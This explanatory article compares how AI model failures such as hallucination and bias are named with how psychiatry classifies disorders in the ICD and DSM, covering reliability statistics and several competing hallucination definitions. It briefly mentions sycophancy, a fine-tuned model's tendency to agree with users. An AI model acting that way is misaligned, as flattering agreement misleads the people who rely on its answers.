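# How failures of AI models are described, named and classified

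## Symptoms, signs, diseases and model failures

Artificial intelligence (AI) models fail in ways that recur from one system to the next. For example, a chatbot may cite a paper that its supposed author never wrote, or a program that screens job applications may reject qualified women more often than qualified men. Some failures may not show in the output, such as when a network comes to encode very different inputs in nearly the same way. Researchers call a recurring departure from a system's purpose a failure mode, and they have borrowed names for failure modes from psychiatry ("hallucination"), statistics ("bias") and engineering ("saturation"). In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to organize these names into a classification. Some modeled their work on medicine, particularly the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders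 (DSM).

Loose naming makes it harder to combine findings across studies. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a literature review, gathered 21 sources but could not combine their numbers, because the studies differed in design, model, setting, outcome measure and what they counted as a hallucination.

### One false answer, described four ways

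Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models, to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known computer scientist. The model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That paper is real and famous, but Karpathy did not write it. When the researchers asked the same question about a less prominent colleague, the model replied that it could not name a paper with confidence.

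The user saw a fluent, specific answer with no sign of doubt. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* calls this a "hallucination", meaning a plausible but false statement from a language model. Anyone who has the output and knows the facts can apply that description without access to the model.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism inside the network that makes the model decline to answer unless internal patterns that respond to familiar names suppress it. Karpathy's name weakly activated some of these patterns, although the model could not give a correct paper title. When the researchers turned the patterns down far enough, the model declined to answer. This account is partial because their method captures only a fraction of the computation behind any reply.

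It also leaves open why a model guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, look for the cause in training and testing. A model can learn grammar from repetition, but a one-off detail follows no pattern, and they show mathematically that errors on such details are unavoidable even if the training text contains no mistakes. Later stages of training aim to correct those errors, but the usual accuracy scores work against this because they give a point for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance. The argument applies to language models in general, and nobody has traced the Karpathy answer to particular training texts.

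This case caused almost no harm; at worst, someone might have copied a wrong reference. In a more serious case, ChatGPT falsely told a man that he had killed his children. *Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025), by researchers in Tokyo and New Delhi, presents that incident as a clinical case report, with the diagnosis "hallucination disorder" and a severity grade of four.

Failures could be classified by any of these descriptions, and each would group the same answers differently. A classification by appearance would put the wrong reference and the murder accusation together, since both are confident falsehoods about a person, while one by harm would put them far apart. Outsiders cannot determine whether the two share a mechanism if the developer keeps the model's internal workings closed.

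### How a language model produces an answer

A language model predicts the next piece of text. The program splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and the units in each layer compute new numbers from those in the layer before. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation, and a layer's full list of activations for an input is a representation of that input. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It does not look anything up unless developers attach a search tool or a database. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that the output is a plausible continuation, which is why a confident sentence can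 be wrong.

Researchers can record activations and look for patterns in them. Ferrando and three co-authors (2024) used sparse autoencoders, a tool that splits activations into many separate patterns. They found patterns that differ according to whether the model can recall facts about the athlete or film in the question. They could make a model refuse to answer questions about people and things it could recall facts about by strengthening such a pattern. The Anthropic researchers did the same kind of experiment on Claude.

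The network's weights are numbers that determine how strongly one unit influences another, and developers set them by training. In pre-training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a vast body of existing text. The model picks up the errors and prejudices of that text along with its knowledge. Developers then fine-tune the model by adjusting the weights further, often using human ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and behaves helpfully. Fine-tuning can also introduce faults, such as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

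After a chatbot has been trained, the company that runs it can still shape its answers through a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation that may contain a role, rules or background documents. The system prompt is part of the input, so it changes the model's activations but not its weights. In *Model Medicine*, a proposal for a clinical science of AI models, Jeong (2026) calls the weights the Core and everything around them (instructions, memory, tools, setting) the Shell. He points out that a badly written system prompt and a fault in the weights can produce the same harmful output. Rewriting the prompt fixes the first problem, but a fault in the weights may require retraining.

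### The vocabulary of diagnosis

Physicians distinguish a disease from its symptoms and signs. A symptom is something the patient experiences and reports, such as feeling hot and shivery. A sign is something an examiner finds, such as a thermometer reading of 39 °C. Signs include the results of blood tests and scans, so they can come from deep inside the body.

If the patient also has a cough and aching muscles, the physician may recognise a syndrome, a set of symptoms and signs that tend to occur together, whether or not anyone knows the cause. This syndrome is called influenza-like illness, and several viruses can produce it. Influenza itself is a disease in the stricter sense, an abnormal condition that physicians can attribute to a definite cause, here the influenza virus. Everyday medical usage is looser, and many recognised diseases are defined by their symptoms, signs and course, with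 the cause unknown or disputed. Asthma looks like one disease, but researchers now suspect that it is several, each with its own mechanism.

Semiology is the systematic description of symptoms and signs before any diagnosis. Nosology is the classification of diseases and the principles behind it, such as whether to sort fevers by their course or by the microbe that causes them. Diagnosis links the two by matching a patient's symptoms and signs to a disease. Diagnostic criteria are the written conditions a case must meet before it gets a label. Differential diagnosis is the process of distinguishing between diseases that could explain the same symptoms, such as influenza and other infections that cause fever. Comorbidity is the presence of two or more diagnoses in one case, such as influenza and asthma.

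Medical vocabulary does not carry over to AI unchanged, starting with the word "symptom". A patient's report is useful because she has some access to her own condition. Nobody has established that a language model has feelings to report, and its statements about its own workings can be wrong. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the method taught in schools, carrying the one. The researchers had found parallel calculations inside the network, one for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit.

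Each medical scheme for AI therefore redefines the terms. In medicine the patient reports symptoms, but in *Medicine for artificial intelligence* a symptom is a concrete example of an anomaly that users or observers report. A disease is any anomaly that can be classified, even if its cause is unknown, so many of the paper's diseases would count in medicine as syndromes or even as single symptoms. Jeong likens signs to "extrinsic" phenomena, which people observe from outside, and symptoms to "intrinsic" ones, which concern the model's internal integrity. The parallel is awkward because a physician would count an internal finding, such as an abnormal scan, as a sign. Elsewhere Jeong uses "symptom" for the visible misbehaviour that an internal fault may later produce.

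### Three meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Jeong's pair adds to an existing confusion, because two other research fields had already given these words technical meanings. The older usage in work on hallucination comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), a study of programs that summarise documents. The short form of the distinction in the table comes from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022). Research on bias, meaning here a systematic disadvantage for some group of people, uses the words for two ways of measuring it. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of each. An intrinsic metric can show that male words lie closer to career words in a set of embeddings than female words do, and an extrinsic metric can show that a program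 makes more mistakes when a sentence refers to a farmer as "she".

| Where the words occur | What they distinguish | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination research (*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*) | Relation to a source text | The output contradicts the source | The source neither supports nor contradicts the output |
| Bias research (Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues) | Place of measurement | In the word embeddings | In the results of a downstream task, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to |
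| Model Semiology (Jeong) | Place of observation | Found by examining the model's internal workings | Observed from outside, in outputs or behaviour |

The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" conflict across these literatures. An intrinsic hallucination, such as a summary that describes an approved vaccine as rejected, is an extrinsic phenomenon for Jeong because a reader can see it in the text. The false answer about Karpathy is also an extrinsic phenomenon in his scheme, but it is neither an intrinsic nor an extrinsic hallucination in the summarisation sense, since the model had no source document to contradict or go beyond. Jeong lists bias as an extrinsic phenomenon, while bias researchers measure both intrinsic and extrinsic bias.

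### Reliability and validity

Any diagnostic label, whatever its basis, can be judged on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently independent raters give the same case the same label. Validity is how well the label corresponds to something real that predicts the problem's cause, course or response to treatment.

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of cases on which two raters agree, but that figure flatters them when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

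kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Suppose two people separately label 100 chatbot outputs. They agree that 84 are "hallucination" and 4 are "not". They disagree on the other 12, with each rater alone saying "hallucination" on 6. Observed agreement is high, at 0.88, but each rater has used "hallucination" on 90 of the 100 outputs. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would both say "hallucination" 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the time and both say "not" 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

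The low figure reflects a real weakness, because the two raters agreed on only 4 of the 16 outputs that at least one of them labelled "not". If they had agreed on 44 hallucinations and 44 correct answers, again with 12 disagreements, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.76. Kappa depends on how common each label is in the sample, so figures from different samples should be compared with care.

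Jeong wrote his criteria so that two clinicians with the same data would reach the same diagnosis. By March 2026 he had applied them to only one case report, which is not enough to calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between raters. *Medicine for artificial intelligence* presents kappa as a future test.

Even high agreement among raters would not show that a label identifies the cause of a failure or how to fix it. Two nurses with good thermometers will agree almost perfectly on who has a fever, but they can't tell from the fever alone whether an antibiotic will help. The most common intrinsic bias metric always gives the same score for the same embeddings and word lists, yet Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that in most of their experimental conditions the score had no correlation, or a negative one, with bias in the finished application. Raters might likewise agree on every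 hallucination in a sample where some come from gaps in training and others from false statements in a system prompt, but an engineer could not tell from the shared label whether to fix the training or the prompt.

A label or measurement can also be valid for one purpose but not for another. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of the units in a language model are enough to predict whether it will hallucinate. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), researchers switched off such units in three small models and tested them on 200 questions per subject area. The hallucination rate changed by about a fifth of a percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. They concluded that the units are reliable markers of hallucination but that such a small set does not control it, and that control is probably spread across many other units. In Ferrando's experiments, by contrast,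 changing the internal pattern did change the answer. An internal pattern that predicts a failure may therefore be part of the cause or merely accompany it, and researchers cannot determine which from prediction alone.

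## How medicine classifies disease: the ICD and the DSM

The ICD and the DSM both contain many conditions with unknown causes, but people use the two manuals for different purposes, which affects how each one classifies disease.

### What each manual is for

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the ICD, which assigns codes to diseases, injuries and causes of death across all of medicine. Governments use the codes to compile statistics, hospitals use them to keep records, and many insurers use them to settle payments. The manual grew out of an 1893 list of causes of death, and its rules are still designed to produce comparable counts. If a woman has a stroke, becomes bedridden and dies of pneumonia, the rules require the coder to record the stroke as the underlying cause of death because it began the chain of events.

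The ICD must have a place for every case, so it defines its chapters in different ways. Tuberculosis is in a chapter defined by cause (infection), and heart attacks are in one defined by organ system. Another chapter covers symptoms and findings, such as an unexplained fever, for patients who have no diagnosis yet.

The current version, ICD-11, took effect in 2022 and lets coders combine codes. A stem code names a condition and can stand alone. A coder can join two stem codes with a slash, for example to record a duodenal ulcer and the bleeding it has caused. An extension code adds a detail such as severity or side of the body, and has meaning only when attached to a stem code. Combining codes keeps the list short. Ten conditions, each with three severities and two sides of the body, would need 60 ready-made codes but only 15 combinable ones. However, two coders may build different combinations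 for the same patient.

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) publishes the DSM, which covers only mental disorders and gives diagnostic criteria for each. Clinicians have few simple tests for these disorders (Christensen, *Radical changes could be coming to ‘psychiatry’s bible’*, 2026), so they compare what they observe with the written criteria. The current edition, DSM-5-TR (2022), contains more than 300 disorders. American clinicians use the DSM and the ICD together, because DSM-5-TR prints a code from the ICD's tenth revision beside each diagnosis (Psychiatric Times, *Is a New DSM Necessary, and How Should It Look?*, 2026).

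### From groups of symptoms to causes

Thomas Sydenham, a seventeenth-century English physician, wanted to sort diseases into species as botanists sort plants. He recorded which symptoms appeared together and how they changed over time, and he distrusted theories about hidden causes. With this method, physicians could tell scarlet fever from measles by the rash and the course of the illness, long before anyone knew which microbes caused them.

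In 1858 the German pathologist Rudolf Virchow argued that disease consists of changes in the body's cells, which an examiner could look for under a microscope. But the same damage can have different causes. Either alcohol or a virus, for example, can scar a liver. For infections, bacteriologists such as Robert Koch identified the cause by tracing diseases to particular organisms. Physicians could then group together conditions that look very different, such as tuberculosis of the lung, spine and skin, because the same bacterium causes them.

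General paresis was psychiatry's great success of this kind. Nineteenth-century asylum doctors knew it as a syndrome of grandiose delusions, failing memory, slurred speech and spreading paralysis, usually fatal within a few years. In 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the syphilis bacterium in the brains of patients who had died of it. The condition remained common in asylums until penicillin made it preventable and treatable (Miller, 2026, *Reframing “Treatment-Resistant” as “Difficult-To-Treat”*). The earlier description helped pathologists choose which brains to examine. But symptoms alone could not have shown that general paresis and a genital sore the patient may have had twenty years earlier were caused by the same disease.

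### Why DSM-III left out most causes

By the 1970s nobody had found a comparable cause for schizophrenia or depression. Psychoanalysts, whose ideas dominated American psychiatry from the 1940s, looked for causes in unconscious conflict, while other psychiatrists looked in the brain. The first two editions of the DSM described disorders only briefly, which left clinicians much room for their own theories. The US–UK Diagnostic Project found that hospital psychiatrists in New York diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than those in London. When the project's own psychiatrists examined the patients using the same method, most of the difference disappeared.

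DSM-III (1980) replaced the short descriptions with explicit criteria, such as a list of symptoms, a minimum number of them and a minimum duration. A psychoanalyst and a brain researcher could apply the same list without agreeing on why the patient was ill. The committee now planning the next DSM says the manual left out causes because in 1980 there were several conflicting hypotheses and little evidence to decide between them. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026), by the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, quotes and discusses the committee's papers.

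The DSM has never left out causes entirely. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which entered the manual in 1980, requires a traumatic event, and diagnoses for the effects of alcohol or drugs name the substance. Real Psychiatry's *DSM-6?* (2026), a blog post, makes this point in reply to critics who say the DSM ignores causes.

DSM-III also introduced a multi-axial system, in which clinicians recorded five kinds of information separately:

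- Axis I: most mental disorders
- Axis II: personality disorders and some developmental disorders
- Axis III: physical illnesses
- Axis IV: the severity of recent stress
- Axis V: the patient's highest level of functioning in the past year

For a depressed man with diabetes who had just divorced, a psychiatrist would enter depression on Axis I and diabetes on Axis III, and rate the stress of the divorce on Axis IV. The psychiatrist could thus record the context of the depression without claiming that the diabetes or the divorce had caused it. Later editions used a single scale for Axis V, and Aftab points out that the same score could mean either serious symptoms or serious difficulty in daily life. The APA dropped the axes in DSM-5 (2013).

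### How 227 combinations lead to one diagnosis

Major depression is a good example of how the criteria work. DSM-5 has nine symptoms for it, which *Depression sum-scores don’t add up* lists:

1. depressed mood
2. loss of interest or pleasure
3. a change in weight or appetite
4. sleeping too little or too much
5. physical agitation or slowing
6. fatigue
7. feelings of worthlessness or guilt
8. trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
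9. recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

To be diagnosed with major depression under the DSM, a patient must have at least five of nine listed symptoms during the same two weeks, and at least one must be depressed mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause distress or impairment, and the clinician must rule out other explanations, such as a drug or a physical illness.

To count the combinations that qualify, start with all the ways to have five or more of the nine symptoms. The number of ways to choose k symptoms from n is n! / (k! × (n − k)!), where n! means n multiplied by every smaller whole number down to 1. For five, six, seven, eight and nine symptoms, this gives:

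126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256

Some of these sets contain neither core symptom, so they do not qualify. They consist of five, six or seven symptoms from the other seven:

21 + 7 + 1 = 29

That leaves 256 − 29 = 227 combinations, the same figure as in *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity*. Zimmerman and colleagues found 170 of these among 1,566 psychiatric outpatients, according to *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*.

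Because the list has only nine symptoms, two patients who each have five must share at least one. They may still have little in common, since a single item can cover opposites, such as sleeping three hours a night and sleeping fourteen. Counting these opposites and other sub-symptoms separately gives roughly 1,000 combinations, and some pairs of patients then share no symptom. Such a rule is polythetic, which means that members of the category must have enough features from a list but need not all share any one of them.

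The threshold of five is a convention. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, said of the alternatives that “4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much.” Aftab contrasts this with high blood pressure, where physicians choose thresholds to manage the risk of heart disease. The list of symptoms is also open to dispute. ICD-11 adds hopelessness as a tenth symptom and still requires five. A patient with depressed mood, hopelessness, insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration therefore has enough symptoms for depression in ICD-11 but only four of the nine in DSM-5.

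### Whether two clinicians agree

Explicit criteria were supposed to make diagnosis reliable. Regier and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, tested whether they did under ordinary clinical conditions at eleven academic centres. They took patients as they arrived, grouped them by existing diagnosis or symptoms to include enough people with rarer disorders, and randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians. The clinicians, who did not know the patient's earlier diagnoses, each interviewed the patient separately in the usual way and then completed a computer checklist of the criteria. The two interviews were four hours to two weeks apart, as *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III* reports.

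The researchers obtained precise enough estimates of kappa for 23 diagnoses. Fourteen had a kappa of at least 0.40, which they called good or very good. They called six others "questionable" (0.20 to 0.39) and three "unacceptable" (below 0.20). The table gives a selection.

| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites combined | Kappa at individual sites |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.80 |
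| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.69 | 0.66, 0.72 |
| PTSD (adults) | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | One site |
| Major depressive disorder (adults) | 0.28 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27, 0.42 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | One site |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | −0.004 | −0.04, 0.19 |

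The low kappa for major depression cannot be due to new wording, because its criteria had not changed since DSM-IV. For generalised anxiety, the researchers compared the old criteria with the proposed new ones and found little difference. The number of permitted symptom combinations does not explain the results either. Generalised anxiety requires at least three of six symptoms, which allows only 42 combinations, yet its kappa was even lower than depression's.

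Regier and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement between clinicians to comorbidity. Suppose a veteran has nightmares, low mood and constant worry, and drinks heavily. One clinician may diagnose PTSD, depression, generalised anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another diagnoses only PTSD because it could explain all the symptoms. They then disagree on three of the four diagnoses. Trials of DSM-IV had largely avoided this problem by carefully selecting patients, using highly trained interviewers and often having both raters judge the same videotaped interview.

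The style of interview probably matters too. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports kappas of 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalised anxiety in 60 people who were asked a standard set of questions. The sample was small and the participants differed from those in the field trials, so the gap may not be due to the questions alone. Still, other interviewers reached much better agreement using the written criteria, so the criteria are unlikely to explain all the disagreement. Differences between sites also suggest this. For borderline personality disorder, kappa was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston.

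Psychiatrists disagreed about whether the results were good enough. Before the results came out, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter to a journal, objected to plans to accept low kappas and pointed out that researchers studying skin lesions had called values of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that most diagnoses had shown good to very good reliability. Most had, but major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, had questionable reliability. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, calls this "obviously a problem" and adds that the criteria for major depression cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment.

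### What makes a disorder real

Better agreement would not settle whether major depression is one disorder. In 1970 Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed five kinds of evidence, now known as validators, for deciding such questions:

- Clinical description: patients show a consistent picture.
- Laboratory studies: tests find something that the patients have in common.
- Delimitation: criteria exclude people who have other disorders.
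- Follow-up: patients have a similar course over the years.
- Family studies: the disorder runs in families.

Robins and Guze applied the scheme to schizophrenia. Follow-up and family studies led them to conclude that patients who recovered well from apparent schizophrenia had a different illness, not a mild form of the same one. Later lists of validators, including the one in the field trial report, add response to treatment. The validators can conflict. For example, two disorders may follow different courses but share many genes, and Robins and Guze gave no rule for deciding which evidence should count more.

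In 2003, Robert Kendell and Assen Jablensky proposed calling a diagnosis valid only if it has a natural boundary. This is a stricter test than the usual one, which also counts prediction as evidence of validity. Researchers can show a boundary by finding that few patients have symptoms midway between the disorder and similar ones, or by finding a difference in kind beneath the symptoms, such as the gene mutation in Huntington's disease. Most psychiatric diagnoses fail this test, but Kendell and Jablensky argued that many are still useful because they help clinicians predict a patient's course or choose a treatment. On their account, schizophrenia can be a useful diagnosis even if it has no natural boundary with bipolar disorder.

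Evidence on depression suggests why natural boundaries matter for treatment. About 27% of depressed patients have raised levels of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. According to DSM committee findings summarised by Aftab, these patients respond better to certain other antidepressants than to the widely used selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs). If that result holds up, two patients with the same symptoms may need different drugs.

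In 1992, Jerome Wakefield defined a disorder as a "harmful dysfunction" to distinguish it from ordinary misfortune. A dysfunction occurs when a mechanism in the body or mind fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and it is a disorder only if it harms the person by the standards of their society. A child who cannot read because nobody has taught her is badly off but has no disorder, whereas a child who cannot read despite good teaching, because of a fault in the brain, does have one. A failed kidney is a dysfunction, but it may do no harm if the other kidney takes over its work.

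Critics reply that researchers often cannot establish what a mental mechanism evolved to do. Low mood after a defeat might be a fault or a useful signal to give up. The DSM's definition of a disorder also refers to dysfunction but does not define it, and Aftab argues that in practice its meaning depends on everyday expectations of how people should function. A language model has no evolved functions, so anyone who applied the test to one would have to rely on the purposes of its developers or users, which may conflict.

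### Comorbidity and two alternatives to the DSM

About 45% of people with a psychiatric diagnosis meet the criteria for more than one, according to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* (2025). One disorder may lead to another, as when an anxious person starts drinking to stay calm, or a shared cause may produce both. The overlap may also come from the criteria themselves. Poor sleep, fatigue and trouble concentrating count towards major depression, and they also meet the three-symptom requirement for generalised anxiety, which requires persistent worry as well.

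Recorded comorbidity also depends on the manual's rules. DSM-III ranked diagnoses, so that one such as schizophrenia or major depression could exclude a lower-ranked one such as generalised anxiety. A large population study then showed that this hierarchy discarded useful clinical information, and later editions removed some of the exclusions. Removing an exclusion raises the number of patients with two diagnoses even if the patients have not changed.

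Around 2009, the US National Institute of Mental Health responded to these problems by starting to develop a research framework called the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC). Researchers who use RDoC start from a basic function, such as the response to threat, and study it through genes, brain circuits, behaviour and patients' own reports. They might recruit everyone who attends an anxiety clinic, whatever the diagnosis, and test whether a strong startle reflex predicts who will benefit from a treatment. RDoC does not give clinicians diagnoses to use.

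The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which a consortium published in 2017, starts from symptoms. Researchers collect data on many symptoms in large groups of people and use statistics to find which ones rise and fall together. They gather narrow groups of symptoms into broader ones, such as distress and fear, and these into still broader spectra. Major depression and generalised anxiety both come under distress, so a patient with both may have a high score on one dimension rather than two separate disorders. According to Aftab, HiTOP's broad spectra are more stable over time than DSM categories and more strongly linked to validators. However, symptoms can rise together for different reasons. Several viruses cause influenza-like illness, for example, and no analysis of symptoms alone would separate them.

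Defenders of categories reply that clinicians must make yes-or-no decisions. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Mental Health Pathfinders* podcast, Maria Oquendo, who chairs the committee on the future DSM, accepts that the present categories are partly arbitrary and may not "carve nature at its joints", but argues that the manual still needs them because a doctor must decide whether a patient has a disorder before choosing a treatment. Even with a dimensional system, someone must choose the score at which treatment begins. As for biology, her colleague Jonathan Alpert says in the same podcast that psychiatry has no validated biomarkers (measurable biological signs of a disease) except for Alzheimer's.

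### Plans for the next DSM

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) set up its Future DSM Strategic Committee in 2024. The committee's task includes following scientific developments that could affect the manual's structure and criteria, according to speakers in a session at the APA's 2025 annual meeting, now a course called *Future of the DSM* (2026). In January 2026 the committee published five papers with proposals, which *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) summarises. Under the proposals, an assessment would have four parts: the patient's circumstances and functioning, biological factors, diagnoses, and symptoms that occur across many disorders.

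Aftab retells an example from one of the papers, in which a patient has prolonged grief disorder, PTSD and alcohol use disorder. The clinician would record these diagnoses with their severity, and add her low income, the threat of losing her job, abuse in childhood, irritable bowel syndrome, an overactive response in one brain region and general anxiety. Like the old multi-axial system, the plan records physical illness, stress and functioning separately. Another change would let a clinician with little information start with a broad label such as "psychosis" and make it more specific later.

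The committee also wants the DSM to address the causes of mental disorders. Oquendo said in KIOS's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* (2026) that perhaps the most salient criticism of the DSM was that it did not address cause. The committee proposes to acknowledge that biology and environment act together to produce mental disorders, but not to sort disorders by cause. Anand Kumar, who served on the committee until August 2026, said in Hughes-Castleberry's interview *'Now you actually have a blood test'* that diagnosis would remain clinical. For most disorders, biological findings would only add context.

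The APA intends to publish the next edition of the DSM mainly online and update it more often, but as of January 2026 it had set no strict timetable. In May, Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) reported that the name would change to Diagnostic and Scientific Manual. The same month, Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026) objected that the plans largely overlook the lack of validity. As a partial remedy, Aftab has proposed publishing the evidence on reliability, prediction and stability beside each diagnosis. Readers could then see that schizophrenia has far stronger support than disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a childhood diagnosis introduced in DSM-5 whose kappa in the field trials ranged from 0.06 to 0.49.

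## Hallucination: one word for several failures

In AI research, "hallucination" usually means output that lacks support, but researchers disagree about what should support it. Some compare the output with a source document, some with facts about the world, and others with the model's training text. The same sentence can therefore be a hallucination in one paper and a correct answer in another.

### Summaries that distort or add

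Researchers in computer vision used the word "hallucination" before anyone applied it to large language models, according to *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026). In that field it could describe something useful, such as adding plausible detail to a blurred photograph of a face. Researchers in translation and summarisation began using it to name a fault.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a 2020 study by Google researchers, counts any part of a summary as a hallucination if the source document does not support it. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document. For example, one program's summary of a BBC article about the London mayoral election called the candidate Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds something that nobody could infer from the document. Another program's summary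 of the same article gave the first name "Nigel" to a politician the article calls Zac.

The later *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* defined intrinsic hallucination more narrowly, as output that contradicts the source, and many papers repeat that definition. Under it, "Nigel" would probably be labelled intrinsic, because it contradicts the article, and the claim about Khan extrinsic, because whether he had once been mayor can't be determined from the article.

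A simpler case makes the later definitions easier to compare. Suppose the source is one sentence, "The trial enrolled 120 patients in Osaka", and a program that has read it produces one of these outputs:

- "The trial enrolled 210 patients."
- "A government agency funded the trial." This is true, but the source does not mention it.
- "A drug company funded the trial." This is false, and the source does not mention it either.
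- "The trial enrolled 120 patients", followed by a reference to a paper that does not exist.

Under the 2020 definitions, "210 patients" is an intrinsic hallucination, and each of the other outputs contains an extrinsic one, even though the statement about the funder is true. The Google researchers called a true addition a "factual hallucination" and considered it acceptable if it improved the summary. They acknowledged that their field had no consensus on this.

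They needed the extra category because the label "hallucination" did not separate good summaries from bad ones unless someone also checked the facts. For 500 BBC articles, annotators examined one-sentence summaries by four programs and by the BBC's own journalists. All three annotators found a hallucination of the same type in 73% to 79% of the programs' summaries, and in 77% of the journalists'. The journalists had used background knowledge, and the researchers presumed that their additions were true. Over 90% of the programs' extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous.

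The study also found that annotators agreed less about the type of failure than about whether a summary was true. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Kappa was between 0.67 and 0.73 for labelling each word as faithful, intrinsically hallucinated or extrinsically hallucinated, and between 0.88 and 0.91 for judging whether a summary was true. These conditions favoured agreement, because the annotators had trained in two pilot rounds and compared a single sentence with a single article.

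### When there is no source text

Chatbot users often supply no document. If someone asks how many patients the Osaka trial enrolled, the answer has no source to contradict, so it cannot be an intrinsic hallucination. Every answer, including "120", is extrinsic in the original sense, so the category no longer distinguishes failures from successes.

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2023) replaced the old pair of categories with factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. A factuality hallucination contradicts real-world facts or invents them. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the supplied context or the answer's own logic. These categories provide a standard for judging chatbot answers, but they can overlap. For example, if the Osaka source is accurate, "210 patients" is both a factuality and a faithfulness hallucination.

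In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) kept the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination but redefined them. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data. They treat truth separately, as "factuality". In their example, a model's training data end in September 2023, and a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The answer "Tokyo" is wrong but is not a hallucination, because it matches the training data. If a user instead supplies a document which says that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and asks where the document says they were held, the answer "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Games really took place there.

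Bang and colleagues separate the two problems because they need different remedies. A developer can reduce hallucination by training a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, but this teaches it no new facts. A search tool can supply them.

Their definition is hard to apply because companies rarely publish training data. HalluLens gets around this by using new questions generated from Wikipedia, which most developers have probably trained on, and questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented bookshop in Hong Kong. No training data could support a description of the shop, so the model should decline to give one.

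*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names, with a prompt that allowed them to answer "NA". About a third of the 11,399 responses classified the species anyway. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. Both are small models, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

### The Osaka outputs under four schemes

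The table applies four definitions to the Osaka outputs. The last column uses the definition from OpenAI, a plausible but false statement.

| Output | *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* | Huang | Bang and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "210 patients" | Intrinsic | Faithfulness, and also factuality if the source is accurate | Intrinsic | Hallucination, if the source is accurate |
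| True funder, not in the source | Extrinsic | Not factuality; faithfulness if the user wanted only what the source says | Depends on the training data and on how one reads "intrinsic" | Not a hallucination |
| False funder | Extrinsic | Factuality | Extrinsic, unless the training data contain the same error | Hallucination |
| "120 patients" with an invented citation | Citation extrinsic, number faithful | Factuality | Citation extrinsic | Hallucination |

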